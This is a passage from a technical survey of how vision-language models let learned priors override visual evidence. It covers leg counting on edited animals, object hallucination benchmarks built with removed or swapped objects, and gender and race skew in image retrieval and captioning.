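The VLM answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. The probe does show that the encoder's output differs between the two groups of pictures, and that most of this difference remains at the last layer. But Gemini made the five-legged pictures by generating a four-legged animal and then editing it to add a leg, so the probe may have learned to recognise traces of editing as well as legs.

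The results on rectangles also complicate the conclusion, because the VLM got only 65.5% of them right, although a probe on its last layer made no mistakes. The VLM failed to use much of the available information even when no prior interfered. Its language model has only half a billion parameters, so these results may not apply to GPT-4.1 or o3.

A 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which covers recoloured animals and reshaped road signs as well as altered leg counts, includes a similar control for larger models. Qwen3-VL 32B counted up to eight circles correctly 93.8% of the time, but got only 4.2% of the altered animals right. A prior is the natural explanation for much of that difference, though overlapping legs may also be harder to count than separate circles on a plain background. Gemma-4 31B did worse on the circles (54.4%) and better on the altered animals (21.3%), so its errors are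 harder to attribute to a prior.

Other results from Vo and colleagues suggest that weak visual evidence contributes to the errors. The five models scored 17.6% on shoe logos and 0.4% on car logos, which take up less of the picture. They also counted separate stars on flags more accurately than adjoining stripes (11.8% against 4.5%). In another experiment, o4-mini received two solved examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because most answers were now a different wrong number.

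Models trained to point at objects count legs much more accurately. Moondream-2B lists the coordinates of each object it finds, and the length of the list is the count. It scored 74.4% on the altered animals, although it is probably far smaller than the five main models. Molmo-72B scored 48.9% overall and 90.1% on the questions where it pointed. Marking each leg separately gives a model less opportunity to recall a number, but it also makes counting more reliable, so either could explain the improvement. The improvement didn't extend to every subject. Three pointing models averaged 36.0% on VLMBias as a whole, but only 15.2% on logos and 6.2% on the grids.

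In a small online survey, people with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96%. They counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds, so the extra legs are easy for people to see. The lower scores show that not every question is easy to answer at a glance.

### Hiding what identifies the object

If a prior causes the error, hiding what the object is should reduce errors. Vo and colleagues cut animals and logos out of their surroundings, and redrew the flags and boards without the parts that made them recognisable. "Background" in this test therefore includes anything that identifies the subject, such as the car around an Audi badge.

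| | With background | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.05% | 38.14% |
| Matches the prior | 75.70% | 35.12% |
| Other wrong answers | 7.25% | 26.74% |

Accuracy more than doubled, which is good evidence that recognising the subject contributed to the errors, although removing the surroundings may also have made the remaining parts easier to count. Only about half of the answers that stopped matching the prior became correct. The rest became other wrong answers, so the models still often miscounted without the prior. When Vo and colleagues instead wrote the subject's name above the picture, average accuracy fell to 12.56%.

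Wang and colleagues hid the object's identity inside the model, without changing the image. Their software matched each image vector in the language model to words with a similar meaning. For a three-legged peacock, some vectors matched "peacock" and others "leg". They blocked the "peacock" vectors while the model produced its answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of vectors chosen at random from elsewhere in the picture.

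Blocking the animal's identity raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and altered animals from 32.1% to 46.3%, while the random block lowered it to 28.2%. For Gemma-4 31B, blocking the identity raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%, and the random block lowered it to 36.5%. On ordinary animals alone, blocking the identity lowered Qwen's accuracy from 68.2% to 63.5%, as one would expect if it sometimes relies on the animal's identity to answer correctly. These results are more direct evidence for a prior than the background test, because the picture stays the same.

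### Colours and sizes

A model's strong prior about an object does not always determine its prediction. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), Michal Golovanevsky and five co-authors edited the colours and sizes of familiar objects, for example making a strawberry blue, and followed the models' predictions from layer to layer. The predictions reflected the usual colour or size in the earlier layers, then shifted towards what the picture showed in the middle to late layers.

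That differs from the leg experiment, in which the information was still present in the last layer but the answer usually followed the prior. The kind of feature may explain the difference. A blue strawberry is blue across its whole surface, so the evidence appears in many patches, whereas a fifth leg occupies only a few. Zero-shot results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. Qwen3-VL 32B named the colour of 70.0% of the recoloured animals correctly, compared with 4.2% accuracy on legs. But choosing among six colours is also easier than counting, whether or not a prior is involved.

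### Longer reasoning and closer views

Telling the models to look more carefully improved their accuracy on VLMBias only slightly. An instruction to rely only on what is visible raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking the models to double-check raised it by 2.7 points.

Vo and colleagues also measured how the accuracy of o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 varied with the length of their reasoning. As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined. They attribute the decline to overthinking, but a model may simply reason for longer about questions that are hard for it. The share of answers that fit the usual version of the object kept falling, even as accuracy declined.

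Access to tools for cropping and zooming raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%. The model used them on 30% of the questions and got 51.6% of those right. Because it chose when to use them, that figure can't be used to predict its accuracy if it used them on every question. Even with tools, its accuracy on questions about legs was only 8.3%.

Sun and colleagues removed the model's choice of tool from the comparison. Their PriVE-Bench pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones in five areas: whether an object or part is present, counts, fashion items, common objects and brain scans. For the scans, they replaced the tumour region with the same region from a different type of MRI image. A model that relies on the surrounding tissue will then misidentify the MRI type of the tumour region. The misleading evidence is in the picture itself, as with the patterned grids.

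An extension called PriVE-Tools adds a box or outline around the relevant part of the picture, a crop, or an enlarged view, with no label or arrow that would reveal the answer. The question stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the added view. Crops and enlargements helped the closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had a weak or negative average effect on several open models. Showing the ordinary and altered pictures together also helped in some cases but did not reliably remove the errors.

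Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% on PriVE-Bench's ordinary pictures and 46.6% on the altered ones. GPT-5 scored 46.7% on the altered pictures and 30.7% on VLMBias, but its two scores aren't comparable because the 
questions differ. Each PriVE-Bench question follows a statement of the usual fact, which makes it harder, but some are yes/no or multiple-choice, which makes them easier to guess. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

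### ContraSense

Instead of editing photographs, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated complete scenes that contradict common knowledge. Their benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 questions and covers five kinds of violation:

- an unlikely setting, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom
- a wrong attribute, such as a black banana
- a wrong size, such as a cat taller than buildings
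- a physical impossibility, such as a glass of water floating in mid-air
- a state that contradicts the object's nature, such as a burning ice cube

For each scene, a language model wrote a caption and six multiple-choice questions, and an image generator drew the scene. Five people then checked the results and removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger". The best closed model reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 96.04% for people and 20% for guessing among the five options.

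The gap is large, but ContraSense can't show how much of it comes from priors. It doesn't pair its unusual scenes with ordinary versions, so a model may fail on the burning ice cube because the question would be hard in any picture. Many of the questions are also about something other than the unusual feature. For example, when a question asks how many black bananas there are, the expectation that bananas are yellow doesn't conflict with the correct count.

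Lin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, Contra-Acc, which gives each picture the score of its worst answer. If $p_{ij}$ is the score for question $j$ about picture $i$, the picture's score is

$$S_i=\min_{1\le j\le 6}p_{ij}$$

A single wrong answer reduces a picture's Contra-Acc score to zero. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all six right for only 53% of the pictures. A low Contra-Acc can therefore reflect occasional mistakes spread over many pictures rather than a consistent failure on unusual ones.

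### Do solved examples help?

A user can also put solved examples in the prompt before the question, such as a picture of a five-legged lion with the answer "five". This method, called in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. Vo and colleagues reported that it did not help on VLMBias. Wang and colleagues later found large gains and attributed the earlier result to too few examples with too little variety in the answers.

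The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, as the accuracy on altered animals shows:

| Study | Model | Examples in the prompt | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | o4-mini | 2 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Vo and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 2 | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 32B | 16 | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-4 31B | 16 | 21.3% | 70.1% |

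The only model that examples did not help was o4-mini. Its reasoning sometimes rejected the examples' labels, even when the prompt described them as verified. GPT-4.1 improved with examples, and reached 60.8% when the prompt also hinted that the number of legs was unusual.

GPT-4.1 may have reached that result without counting legs. One of its two examples always showed a five-legged animal, and 68 of the 91 test animals had five legs, so a model that always answered "five" would score 75%. Wang and colleagues made copying less useful by including ordinary and altered animals with one to five legs, with about the same number of examples for each answer.

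Their controls also show that the content of the examples matters. On the mixture of ordinary and altered animals, 16 examples raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy from 32.1% to 54.4%. Examples of counting plain shapes raised it to 43.5%, so practice at the task helped even without unusual animals. When Wang and colleagues replaced the example pictures with blank ones, accuracy fell to 28.4%.

The benefit extends beyond legs. Across all five tasks, which also include judging the direction an object faces and its position relative to another object, 16 examples raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only clarified the answer format, they would presumably have helped equally with both.

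Wang and colleagues explain the gains as a shift from recalling the usual answer to using the evidence in the picture. They found that, after the examples, models gave less attention to the vectors for the animal's identity and more to those for the relevant feature. But the examples also indicate that unusual animals are common in this test, so they may weaken the model's prior without making it rely more on the picture. A weaker prior makes errors more likely when the animal is normal, and Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting the legs of ordinary animals fell by 7.0 points with the examples.

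Either way, the model must already have some usable evidence of the extra leg, or a weaker prior would only produce different wrong answers. The examples helped less with four or five legs than with fewer, and they brought no reliable gain when Qwen3-VL counted 8 to 16 plain shapes, where it had no prior to overcome. On these harder counts, the model seems to be limited by its ability to count.

It is unclear why o4-mini benefited so little. It may have needed more than the two examples it received. Reasoning before answering may also be the cause, but Wang and colleagues found no consistent difference when they turned reasoning on for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. Neither study tested o4-mini with the 16 varied examples that Wang and colleagues used, a test that would separate the two explanations.

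## Removing and inserting objects and parts

Generative VLMs also misjudge whether an object is in a picture at all, which should be easier to tell than how many legs a dog has. For example, a model may report a fork beside a plate when the table has no fork. Reporting an object or part that is not in the image is called object hallucination.

### How a plate can produce a fork

The usual explanation is co-occurrence. Forks and plates appear together in so many training pictures that a plate becomes evidence of a fork. If, for example, 5% of all photographs contain a fork but 60% of those with a plate do, detecting a plate raises the odds of a fork from 1:19 to 3:2. If the model then detects no fork, and it misses only 10% of real forks, the odds fall to 3:20 and "no" is the better answer. If it misses 80%, the odds fall only to 6:5, so "yes" is still the better answer. Co-occurrence should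 therefore matter most for objects that a model has trouble detecting.

ImageNet classifiers make a related error when they label an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". Unlike a VLM, which can answer that there is no hummingbird, a classifier must output one of its classes.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern in captions by four generative VLMs. In photographs with a dining table, the ten kinds of object that most often accompany tables made up 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects. If hallucinations were spread evenly across the 80 kinds in MS-COCO, ten kinds would make up 12.5%. The table doesn't explain all of the excess, because the ten most common kinds overall made up 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects across all the photographs, and the two lists probably overlap.

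Hallucinated objects also seem to have weak representations in the models' image vectors. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, measured how strongly the image vectors in LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP pointed to each object's name. Objects in the picture scored higher than absent ones. Subtracting an object's direction from the image vectors removed 83% to 86% of the hallucinated objects from the captions, but only 7% to 16% of the real ones. In LLaVA, the image vectors come before the user's prompt, so the prompt's wording can't have produced these weak representations, but another object in the picture, such as a plate, could have.

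### Yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues also created POPE, which became the standard test of object hallucination. It asks questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" about 500 MS-COCO photographs, with three questions per photograph about objects it contains and three about objects it doesn't. The random version uses randomly chosen absent objects, the popular version uses those most common in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

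InstructBLIP did best of the five models in 2023. Its published scores imply that it answered "yes" for about 16% of the objects counted as absent in the random version, 31% in the popular version and 45% in the adversarial one. This fits the idea that co-occurrence causes hallucinations. However, some of those answers may have been right, because objects that suit a scene are more likely to be present but unlabeled. Three of the other models answered "yes" to at least 95% of all questions, so their errors are little evidence about the effect of context.

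POPE's main weakness is that a correct answer doesn't show what the model based it on. Suppose a model can't detect forks and answers "yes" whenever it detects a plate. It will be right about every photograph that has both or neither, but wrong about one with a plate and no fork. The adversarial version includes such photographs, but a wrong "yes" there could also mean that the model mistook a knife for a fork. Removing the fork from a photograph that has both, then repeating the question, would show whether the original "yes" depended on the fork.

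In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% of those in unusual places, such as a warehouse. Among pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. These false reports are good evidence that a street scene makes the model more likely to report a hydrant. The difference in recognition is weaker evidence that the setting matters, because hydrants in warehouses may also look different.

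Researchers still use POPE. For instance, *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tests its method on 9,000 POPE questions. In *HulluEdit*, Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 scores 87.8% accuracy on POPE's random version, 82.5% on the popular version and 77.6% on the adversarial version. The same model does much worse when an object is removed from the picture.

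### BEAF

For BEAF, Moon and colleagues took 500 photographs from the same part of MS-COCO that POPE uses and made 1,727 edited versions, an average of 3.45 per photograph. Each edit removes one kind of object. The dataset has 26,118 image-question pairs, 5,653 with the original photographs and 20,465 with the edited versions.

The removal takes three stages:

1. SAM, a program that outlines objects, finds the object inside the box that MS-COCO provides. (MS-COCO also provides outlines, but these often miss part of the object.) The software widens the outline slightly, and an inpainting model called LaMa fills the hole. Moon and colleagues found that LaMa removed objects better than diffusion models did.
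2. Annotators look for bad outlines, leftover shadows and poor fills. They accept the good pictures and set aside the rest.
3. People repair the faulty pictures by hand.

The table shows results for six models from 2023. True understanding is again the share of removal pairs where the model answers "yes" before the removal and "no" after it.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | True understanding | "Yes" to the object, before → after removal | Changed answers about other objects |
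|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 74.9% | 24.3% | 96.4% → 72.2% | 6.4% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 71.5% | 11.1% | 95.5% → 84.7% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 79.7% | 32.6% | 93.9% → 61.4% | 5.6% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 82.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% → 51.9% | 5.2% |
| Shikra 7B | 84.5% | 52.7% | 83.9% → 31.6% | 5.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 69.1% | 24.6% | 96.7% → 72.1% | 7.0% |

LLaVA 1.5 13B answered three-quarters of all questions correctly, but it still reported 72% of the removed objects as present. These errors have little effect on overall accuracy because few questions are about removed objects (less than 7% if there is one for each edited picture). A model that always answered "no" would also be right on 68% of the questions, which is almost as accurate as mPLUG-Owl2.

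A general tendency to answer "yes" explains only some of these errors. The published precision and recall imply that LLaVA 1.5 13B answered "yes" to about 34% of all questions about absent objects, less than half its rate for removed ones. Shikra answered "yes" to about 12% of questions about absent objects and about 32% of those about removed ones. Either the rest of the scene or traces of the removed object evidently led the models to answer "yes" more often.

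In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model did worse, and the same was true of two families tested on VLMBias. Shikra did best, and Moon and colleagues suggest that its training on object locations helped. Models trained to point at objects also did well on the altered animals in VLMBias.

The models changed 5% to 7% of their answers about objects that the edit did not alter. In one picture, removing a couch made Shikra answer wrongly about a book. BEAF has no control edit, such as removing an unimportant patch of wall, to show whether the models were responding to context or to small changes in the pixels.

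### Shadows, edges and new objects

Removing an object can leave traces of it in the image. Moon and colleagues give the example of a cat's tail that remains after the rest of the cat is removed. SAM's outlines also leave out shadows, so an object's shadow can remain. A model that reports the object because of such traces is wrong, but it has used visible evidence and not just the setting. A test that counts these answers as hallucinations overstates the effect of co-occurrence.

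The outline of a removed object can also remain visible. If the mask around a brown dog is too tight, a thin rim of brown pixels may be left behind. A fill that is smoother than the surrounding carpet can also reveal the dog, because the smooth patch has the dog's shape. Widening the mask removes the rim, but it also erases more of the background and may damage a neighbouring object that the test question is about.

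The automatic pipeline in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) widens each object's mask and smooths its edge before LaMa fills the hole. It accepts only objects that cover 1.5% to 20% of the image, barely overlap with others and are not close to the border. These rules should produce cleaner removals, but the 1.5% minimum excludes very small objects, such as most forks, which are probably the objects a model is most likely to infer from context.

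*SmartEraser* (2025) notes that new objects also occasionally appear in the hole. If one is another fork, "yes" is the correct answer, but the test marks it wrong.

Moon and colleagues used CLIP to check whether their removals had worked. The match score between the cropped region and the object's name fell from 53.7 to 47.9, which they take as a sign of success. The drop is fairly small, possibly because the crop still contained traces of the object or because the surroundings were enough to suggest its name.

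One way to avoid pixel traces is to remove the object inside the model. Hosseini and colleagues dropped the image vectors for the part of the picture that contained the object, and the models still reported the object at a high rate. A badly filled hole in the picture can't explain this result, but other traces of the object might. The vectors in a vision transformer exchange information, so those next to the gap may still contain information about the object.

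Photographing a real scene with and without an object gives the cleanest image pairs. *OmniEraser* (2025) uses such pairs, taken from a fixed position, as its test set. Removing the object also removes its shadow and reflection, and neither picture has been through an image generator. The method doesn't work for existing photographs, and few testers could remove objects such as the traffic lights on a street.

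### Swapping in an unlikely object

If an edit replaces a skier with a bear but leaves the skis, a model that infers skis from people may stop reporting them. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing objects in 757 MS-COCO photographs, producing 1,387 edited images and 9,709 image-question pairs.

For each object to be replaced, such as a person, the software picks a companion object that often appears with it, such as skis. It then lists the kinds of object that appear least often with the companion. Gemini chooses the one that would fit best into the picture and writes a description of the new scene. SAM outlines the original object, and the inpainting model FLUX draws the new one in its place. People discard the poor results.

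The questions cover the companion, which is in both pictures; the new object, which is only in the edited picture; and objects that usually accompany the replaced object but are in neither picture. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Companion recognised, original → edited | Right about absent objects, original → edited | New object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 90.9% → 86.4% | 81.1% → 82.2% | 6.8% |
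| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0% → 85.6% | 75.2% → 85.4% | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 88.9% → 86.1% | 72.4% → 79.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.0% → 68.2% | 97.6% → 98.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% → 75.5% | 91.0% → 92.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% → 73.8% | 87.4% → 87.7% | 21.4% |

All nine models recognised the companion less often after the swap, with drops of 1.8 to 8.1 points. The change in context is a likely cause, but the widened mask may also have covered part of the companion, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting can damage nearby objects. Using the same pipeline to replace the skier with another skier would show how much of the drop comes from the editing.

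The questions about absent objects avoid this problem, because an edit can't damage an object that isn't in the image. Kimi-VL's accuracy on them rose by 10.2 points when the original object was removed, so that object had probably been causing some of its hallucinations. For six of the nine models, though, the net rise was 1.5 points or less.

Xu and colleagues treat a missed new object as a sign of reliance on co-occurrence, and suggest that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may be more susceptible than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT. A simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5-VL seems to answer "no" more readily in general. The table shows that it missed 27.3% of the new objects, but also 30.0% of the companions in the untouched photographs, and that it was right about nearly all the absent objects. Six of the nine models missed the out-of-place object less often than they missed the companion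 in the original photograph, so being out of place did not make objects especially hard to recognise.

A swap removes one object and adds another, so it can't show which change affected the answers. In *AutoHallusion*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024) test additions more directly. They insert one object of a familiar pair, such as a coffee maker, and ask the model about the other, such as coffee beans. In other images, they add an unrelated object, such as a cooking pot in an office, and check whether the model fails to detect it.

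AutoHallusion reports that its methods induced hallucinations in models such as GPT-4V and Claude 3 in 97.7% of cases with generated scenes and 98.7% with real photographs. These figures are not error rates for ordinary questions, because the software looks for objects that the tested model associates very strongly or very weakly with the scene and asks about them repeatedly. It can also count a case as a hallucination if the model's answers contradict each other.

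### Familiar objects with a part missing

An airliner without engines contradicts what a model has learned about airliners, whereas a table without a fork is unusual but possible. For *MissingBench-Verified* (July 2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues removed parts like the engines from 118 hand-picked pictures. They made most of the edits with Nano Banana 2, a Google image-editing model, and the rest with an eraser tool, and people checked every picture. The test detects models that report a part that has been removed, whereas the usual error in VLMBias is to overlook an extra leg.

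They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original pictures, the models chose one of the two "visible" answers 93.2% to 98.3% of the time. The table shows their answers for the edited pictures, where "not visible" is correct. The last two columns give the share of "not visible" answers when the prompt included a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part.

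| Model | Clearly visible | Hard to see | Not visible | Not visible, report before the answer | Not visible, report after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 27.1% | 2.5% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 16.9% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
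| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 46.6% | 0.8% | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.3% | 24.6% | 49.2% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 29.7% | 22.0% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

Even the best model reported a part that was missing in about a quarter of the pictures, so this kind of error still occurs in models from 2026. Guo and colleagues chose the pictures as a stress test, so these rates don't measure how often the error occurs in ordinary use. With 118 pictures, a score near 58% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be chance, but the order in the middle of the table is unreliable.

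The ranking also depends on counting "hard to see" as an error on the edited pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score, but it called a missing part clearly visible less often than any other model. Its "hard to see" answers may be hallucinations, or they may reflect doubt about whether the part is hidden or too small to make out. Scores on the original pictures can't distinguish between these explanations, because "hard to see" counts as correct there. A model that always gave this answer would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the edited pictures.

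The detector's report helped most models, though usually only slightly. Guo and colleagues see the remaining errors as a sign that the models are convinced the part is there. But the simulated report always gave "undetected" with low confidence. The low confidence was meant to show that the detector had found nothing, but a model could easily read it as uncertainty about whether the part was missing.

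Real detectors also make enough errors that a model should not rely heavily on their reports. At its default setting, the detector OWLv2 found the part in 47.4% of the original pictures and correctly found nothing in 83.8% of the edited ones. A report of "undetected" is therefore about 1.6 times (0.838/0.526) as likely when the part is missing as when it is present. A model that accounted for these error rates should barely change its answer. It would also help to give the same report with the original pictures. If a model then answered that a visible part was missing, it would simply be following the report.

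Guo and colleagues let three models crop the pictures and adjust their brightness and contrast. The share of "not visible" answers rose from 70.3% to 75.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 47.5% to 51.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash, and stayed at 48.3% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. One model's crop of an aeroplane picture clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) was missing, but the model concluded that its own crop had cut the part off, so the closer view didn't correct the error.

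More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. It answered "not visible" for 65.3% of the edited pictures with no reasoning, 66.1% with low effort and 57.6% with the highest effort. The difference between low and highest effort was not statistically significant. Guo and colleagues take this as support for their view that the error is deeply embedded, but a sample of 118 pictures could easily miss a moderate effect. Between no reasoning and the highest effort, wrong answers of "hard to see" rose from 8.5% to 22.0%, while "clearly visible" fell from 26.3% to 20.3%. If only "clearly visible" counted as a hallucination, these results would suggest a small improvement.

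## Changing the apparent race, gender or age of people in a picture

A person wearing scrubs in a hospital could be a doctor or a nurse. If a VLM answers "doctor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman in the same scrubs and corridor, it is using apparent gender as a spurious feature. To test for this, researchers change the person but keep the scene and the occupation the same, then compare the model's answers or search results. They call race and gender "apparent" because a picture shows only what someone looks like, and most of these tests use pictures of people who don't exist.

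### Twelve versions of one picture

In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) extended the method behind COCO-Counterfactuals from pairs of images to larger sets. They wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" for every combination of six races and two genders, which gives 12 images per set. Other sets combine five physical descriptions (young, old, skinny, obese and tattooed) with gender or with race. Stable Diffusion generated the images in each set together, with shared attention weights to keep the rest of the scene similar.

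Filtering reduced 312,000 candidate sets to 13,824, which contain 170,832 images and cover 158 of the original 260 occupations. In a sample of race-and-gender images, 90.8% matched their captions before the last filter and 97.5% after it. Before that filter, Stable Diffusion failed to draw a woman in 12 of 100 images meant to show Middle Eastern women, but it made no such error with Middle Eastern men.

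Two of the three filters use CLIP, which is also one of the tested models. The last filter favours sets in which CLIP can detect each person's race, gender or physical type, so the test may overstate how strongly CLIP responds to these attributes in general.

### Retrieval skew

To test a contrastive model, Howard and colleagues gave it a neutral text, such as "A construction worker", and had it rank all the images of that occupation. Every group supplies the same number of images, so each should ideally have an equal share of the top results. The skew for a group $g$ among the top $K$ images compares its actual share with its desired share:

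$$\text{Skew}_g@K=\ln\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the top } K}{\text{desired share of group } g}$$

MaxSkew@K is the highest skew of any group. Howard and colleagues set $K$ to the number of groups, which is 12 for combinations of race and gender. If three of the top 12 images show Asian men and no other group appears more than twice, Asian men have a share of 3/12 instead of 1/12, and MaxSkew is ln 3, or 1.10. MaxSkew is 0 if every group appears once, and 2.48 if one group fills all 12 places.

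The table gives the average MaxSkew for three models on occupations held back for testing, before and after fine-tuning on images of the other occupations.

| Attributes varied | CLIP | FLAVA | ALIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1.02 → 0.77 | 0.98 → 0.79 | 1.40 → 1.16 |
| Physical type and gender | 0.87 → 0.71 | 0.92 → 0.81 | 1.28 → 1.02 |
| Physical type and race | 1.19 → 0.87 | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.55 → 1.13 |

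Howard and colleagues describe the skew of all six models they tested as significant, but CLIP's MaxSkew is about 1.02, the same as the average from picking 12 images at random from 12 equally common groups. ALIP's score is well above this level. A model that responded only to the scene would have less skew than random picking, because it would rate all 12 versions of a picture equally and return the complete set. CLIP therefore seems to respond to something that differs within the sets, but MaxSkew can't distinguish between race and gender and small flaws in the images.

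The groups that the models return most often are more informative. For "doctor", OpenCLIP mostly returned Asian men, while SLIP, LaCLIP and ALIP returned Indian men most often. CLIP returned slightly more women than men but no Black women. The absence of Black women means little by itself, since a random choice of 12 would leave out any given group 35% of the time. It is harder to explain by chance why the other four models all returned men most often.

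These results do not show whether web training made the problem worse, because Howard and colleagues did not test ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has no classes for doctors or nurses, so its labels do not directly teach a classifier to link these jobs with men or women. Web captions often name occupations, so such links are a plausible example of a shortcut introduced by training on captions.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on edited people

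Fine-tuning also reduced CLIP's skew on real photographs, from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA and from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender. However, it lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 59.3% to 55.4%.

Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the images in *They're All Doctors* for such training. A language model wrote roughly 8,300 captions for about 270 professions, without mentioning race or gender. An image generator drew three pictures for each caption, and other software masked the face, hair, arms and legs. An inpainting model then made four versions of each picture by filling the masked areas with a different person each time, which gave about 100,000 images. The clothes, tools and background stayed the same.

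They fine-tuned CLIP with its usual loss plus a second loss that pulls together the embeddings of different people in the same scene. To limit the damage to CLIP's other abilities, they then blended the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 were:

| Measure | Original CLIP | Blended model |
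|---|---|---|
| Gender skew on FairFace | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Race skew on FairFace | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Gender skew on PATA | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Race skew on PATA | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Right image in the top five on Flickr | 86% | 86% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 68% | 61% |

Abdel Magid and colleagues balanced FairFace, a set of face photographs, by race and gender. They measured skew over the top 1,000 results, so chance has much less effect than with 12. A gender skew of 0.26 means that one gender makes up about 65% of the results, and 0.13 means about 57%. An even split is a reasonable target because you can't tell from a cropped face whether someone is a flight attendant.

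Performance on the Flickr searches stayed similar, but ImageNet accuracy fell by seven points, and by eight for ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe performance on other tasks as similar, but the ImageNet loss is substantial. A user can choose a lower $\alpha$. Values up to about 0.2 did not reduce ImageNet accuracy, but the skew fell less.

This training teaches CLIP to rely on clothing and surroundings, which many other counterfactual tests treat as shortcuts. A white coat is better evidence than a face that someone is a doctor, but it is not proof. Abdel Magid and colleagues also acknowledge that clothing and pose, which the mask leaves in place, can themselves indicate gender or race.

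### What generative VLMs write about people

For generative VLMs, Fraser and Kiritchenko made a smaller and more carefully chosen set called PAIRS (*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024). It has 50 ambiguous scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They generated the pictures with Midjourney and checked by hand that the four versions matched closely.

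They asked four models from 2023 questions such as whether a person in scrubs was a doctor or a nurse. An answer naming the male-dominated job scored 1, one naming the female-dominated job scored −1, and anything else scored 0. An unbiased model could decline to choose or rely on other cues in the picture, but its average score would be the same for every group. All four models' answers scored significantly higher for pictures of men than for pictures of women.

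In two of the four models, answers to questions about social status, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor, differed significantly between Black and white people. In the ten scenes that could suggest a crime, such as a person opening a window, no model showed a significant difference by race. With only ten scenes, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

When the models wrote freely about the same ten scenes, their text did differ by the person's race or gender in some of them. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime or prison for the Black man, three did for the white man, and none did for the white woman. Fraser and Kiritchenko found clear bias against Black men or women in three of the ten scenes. PAIRS has since become part of *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (2025), which tests compressed versions of generative VLMs.

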